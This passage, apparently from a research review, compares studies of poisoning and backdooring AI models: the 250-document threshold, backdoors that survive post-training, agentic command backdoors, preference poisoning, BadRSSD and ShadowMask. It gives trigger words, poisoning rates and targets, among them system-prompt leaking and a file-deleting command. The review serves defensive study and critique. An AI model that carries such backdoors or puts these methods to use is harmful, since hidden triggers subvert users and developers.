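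The smallest model was the hardest to poison with 250 documents. Its perplexity rose late in training, and by only about 240, compared with roughly 400 to 500 for the other models. With 500 documents, the perplexity curves for all four sizes nearly coincided. So 250 documents is probably not far above the minimum for this behavior, and larger models did not need more documents than smaller ones.

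The number can differ for other behaviors and other ways of spreading the poison. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen and hardly at all on their share of the data. But when poisoned examples filled whole batches of 1,024, the model needed about four batches, or some 4,000 examples, before the backdoor was strong. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, so examples packed into one batch are partly wasted.

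Anthropic argues in its account that the finding helps attackers little, because anyone who can get one page into a training set could make the page longer. But if separate updates matter, a longer page helps only if the training software splits it and spreads the pieces over many batches.

Anthropic also leaves open whether the pattern holds for models with more than 13 billion parameters and for more harmful behaviors, such as writing insecure code or ignoring safety training. Earlier research had found both behaviors harder to instill through poisoning than gibberish output.

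### Is this the same finding as the 300 image-caption pairs?

Souly and colleagues say their study is the first to show that a near-constant number of poisoned documents is enough to poison a model, regardless of dataset size. Carlini and Terzis reached a similar conclusion about contrastive training in 2021, and Carlini worked on both papers.

| | Contrastive training, 2021 | Language models, 2025 |
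|---|---|---|
| Enough poison | 300 image-caption pairs | 250 documents |
| Too little | 75 pairs, once the dataset reached 2 million | 100 documents, at every size |
| Clean data | 50,000 to 3 million pairs | 6 billion to 260 billion tokens |
| Model size | Fixed | Grew with the data in the main comparison |
| Passes over the data | 30 | 1 |
| Measure | Clustering of triggered images | Perplexity after the trigger |

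The similarity between the two counts, 250 documents and 300 pairs, is a coincidence. The contrastive model trained on its poisoned pairs repeatedly, while the language models saw each poisoned document only once, but each document gave them hundreds of tokens to predict after the trigger.

Both results show a threshold above which extra clean data makes little difference. A plausible reason, which applies to both objectives, is that clean data almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to make the model unlearn the response.

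The parallel is weaker for the effect of dataset size alone. Carlini and Terzis kept the model the same while the data grew 60-fold, but in the language experiments the data grew only fourfold at a fixed model size. Over the wider range of dataset sizes, the models grew too, and larger models learn from fewer examples, which may have made up for the dilution of the poison. Further evidence comes from Pythia, which Souly and colleagues gave the same German poison after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean training. The poison worked about equally well each time. Developers normally enlarge models and datasets together, so the result of scaling both matters most to an attacker.

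### What survives post-training

A year earlier, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) had tested in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* whether poison planted in pre-training would still work in a finished chatbot. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO with clean data. The poisoned documents imitated chats in the formats of five other models, because the attacker did not know which format the developer would use.

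Three of the four attacks survived:

| Attack | Intended behavior | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Gibberish after a trigger | Up to 100% of triggered answers were gibberish |
| Context extraction | Repeating the user's prompt after a trigger | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Belief manipulation | Preferring one product, or a false fact, with no trigger | A consistent shift toward the attacker's choice |
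| Jailbreaking | Obeying harmful requests after a trigger | No measurable loss of safety |

Although the attack failed, models given the trigger often produced incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their briefly trained models may not have been capable enough to learn to answer harmful requests coherently. Safety training also directly discourages answering such requests, while ordinary post-training doesn't teach a model to avoid writing gibberish after a strange string. Hubinger and colleagues had found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that backdoors can outlast safety training, but they planted theirs by fine-tuning a model after pre-training.

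The gibberish attack still worked at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, or a million tokens, but had no clear effect at a tenth of that rate. All the models saw the same amount of data, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned tokens from that of their share. The results do fit the later study, in which 100 documents (about 168,000 tokens) were too few and 250 documents (420,000 tokens) were enough. Both amounts fall between the 100,000 and one million tokens tested in 2024. The gibberish backdoor might therefore survive post-training at close to the smallest amount of poisoned data that can create it, though nobody has put the 250-document models through full post-training.

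When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia on 2,000 German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training, the German backdoor's success rate dropped almost to zero. The examples did not contain the trigger, but they trained the model against exactly the behavior that the attacker wanted. A developer can do this for harmful requests, which are known in advance, but it is harder for a behavior that the developer hasn't thought of.

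In follow-up work, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies agents that carry out tasks by writing computer commands. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, backdoors in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters survived clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Without the trigger, the models produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples. These results answer part of the question about harmful behaviors, but at a poisoning rate hundreds of times higher than 250 documents would represent. The backdoor lasted when the poison was worded in what the paper calls a declaration-based design, but was much weaker with a demonstration-based one.

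In that study, larger models retained more of the backdoor. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that larger models retained less of the effect of an attack without a trigger. The attack placed text favoring one side of a comparison in the kind of public discussions that web scrapes collect. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a model of 65 million parameters chose the favored side 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% for a clean model. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this gain from 18.6 points to 7.4, about 40% of its original size. In models of 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15% of the gain remained after fine-tuning. Model size may affect triggered backdoors and general preferences differently, but the two studies also differed in post-training and in the sizes of the models they used.

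How much text an outsider can plant depends on the source. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before a snapshot. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the dataset they sampled from, so an attacker could poison nearly 0.3% of it through Wikipedia alone. Developers do filter their data, and random tokens are fairly easy to catch with a filter that looks for unnatural text, but false product comparisons in good English are harder to catch. Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues show in *Winter Soldier* that poison can teach a language model a behavior that never appears in the training data, so a filter searching for that behavior would miss the poison. They propose this as a way for owners to trace the use of their datasets.

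### BadRSSD and diffusion models for images

A diffusion model learns by removing random noise added to pictures. To generate a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step. Training needs no labels, and the features the network learns can also serve as embeddings. Earlier attacks such as BadDiffusion made image generators produce a chosen picture in response to a trigger. *BadRSSD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its attack as the first on the learned representations of a self-supervised diffusion model.

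Their model cuts a picture into patches of 768 numbers and compresses each patch to a code z₀ of 48 numbers. It then adds noise ε to the code:

$$z_t = \gamma_t z_0 + \sigma_t \varepsilon, \qquad \gamma_t^2 + \sigma_t^2 = 1$$

For example, with σ at 0.6, the code keeps a weight of 0.8. The network learns to recover the clean picture. An extra loss term pushes apart the embeddings of different pictures, as negatives do in contrastive learning.

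For the backdoor, the attacker adds a small patch of noise to the lower right corner of some pictures and trains the network to turn them into a chosen target image. Three losses keep the poisoned codes close to the target's code at every noise level, make the output match the target's pixels and keep the embeddings spread out. The paper describes the central step as shifting the poisoned code z_P toward the target's code z_T:

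$$z_a = z_P + \Delta z, \qquad \Delta z = z_T - z_P$$

Taken literally, the formula makes z_a equal to z_T. The network would then train on the target's code, with no trace of the trigger, and the loss comparing the two codes would always be zero. The actual program presumably does something the formula leaves out.

Wang and colleagues report that their attack reproduces its target more accurately than earlier attacks and resists current defenses. Their attacker trains and releases the model, as in *BadEncoder*, so the work does not show whether poisoned pictures on the web could have the same effect. They also tested the attack only on a model they designed themselves, not on a widely used encoder.

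### Masked diffusion language models

Some newer language models generate text by diffusion. Training hides a random share of the tokens, from almost none to all, and the network learns to predict the hidden ones. To write, the model starts with every position hidden and fills them in over many steps. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* as the first systematic study of training-time backdoors in these models. The study is unusually informative because it compares an attacker who controls training with one who only alters data.

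In normal training, a token x stays visible with probability α_t and otherwise becomes a mask m. Their attack, ShadowMask, changes this for poisoned examples. A hidden token now becomes the trigger word g with probability ρ and a mask otherwise:

$$q'(z_t \mid x) = \mathrm{Cat}\big(z_t;\ \alpha_t x + (1-\alpha_t)\,[\rho g + (1-\rho)m]\big)$$

Here Cat means a random draw with the given probabilities. In the pre-training experiments, ρ was 1, so every hidden token in a poisoned example became the trigger, and the network learned to convert triggers into the attacker's text. Only someone who runs the training software can carry out this attack.

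The comparison attack needs no such access. It inserts the trigger, "scooted" or "smirked", somewhere in the first half of an example and puts the target text at the start of the second half. One target was an instruction to reveal the system prompt, the other a command that deletes the user's files. Cao and colleagues pre-trained a model with 139 million parameters on two text collections. These are the attack success rates across both collections and both triggers:

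| Poisoning rate | Altered data only | ShadowMask |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% to 9% | 79% to 100% |
| 0.5% | 63% to 93% | 100% |
| 1% | 72% to 93% | 93% to 100% |
| 2.5% | 86% to 98% | 100% |

Cao and colleagues call data poisoning ineffective against these models and use this to justify studying a stronger attacker. Their results support this claim only at the lowest poisoning rate. At rates of 0.5% and above, poisoned data alone planted a backdoor that worked most of the time.

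Even so, this took far more poison than the gibberish attack on ordinary language models. The training run processed 75,000 batches of 256 examples, so at a poisoning rate of 0.1% the model was trained on poisoned examples about 19,200 times and still learned almost nothing from them. Part of the difference comes from the test, which required the exact target text rather than any gibberish.

Masking may also play a part, though no experiment has tested this. When the attacker uses the backdoor, the model sees the trigger and almost nothing else. Training rarely presents that situation, because a step that hides most of the text usually hides the trigger too. If the hidden share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, the chance that at least 90% of the text is hidden while the trigger stays visible is

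$$\int_{0.9}^{1}(1-u)\,du = 0.005$$

or one in 200. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, that would happen only about 96 times in the whole run. A next-token model, by contrast, sees the trigger every time it predicts the text that follows. Masked autoencoders, too, rarely lose sight of a large trigger.

The length of the target also mattered. With "smirked" as the trigger and 1% of the data poisoned, a one-token target appeared 1.6% of the time, a five-token target 98.4% and a 36-token target 53.1%. Once the model has filled in one token of a short phrase, that token helps it predict the others, which cannot happen with a one-token target. Cao and colleagues varied the poisoning rate but did not independently vary the dataset size, so their results cannot show whether a fixed number of poisoned examples would also be enough for this objective.
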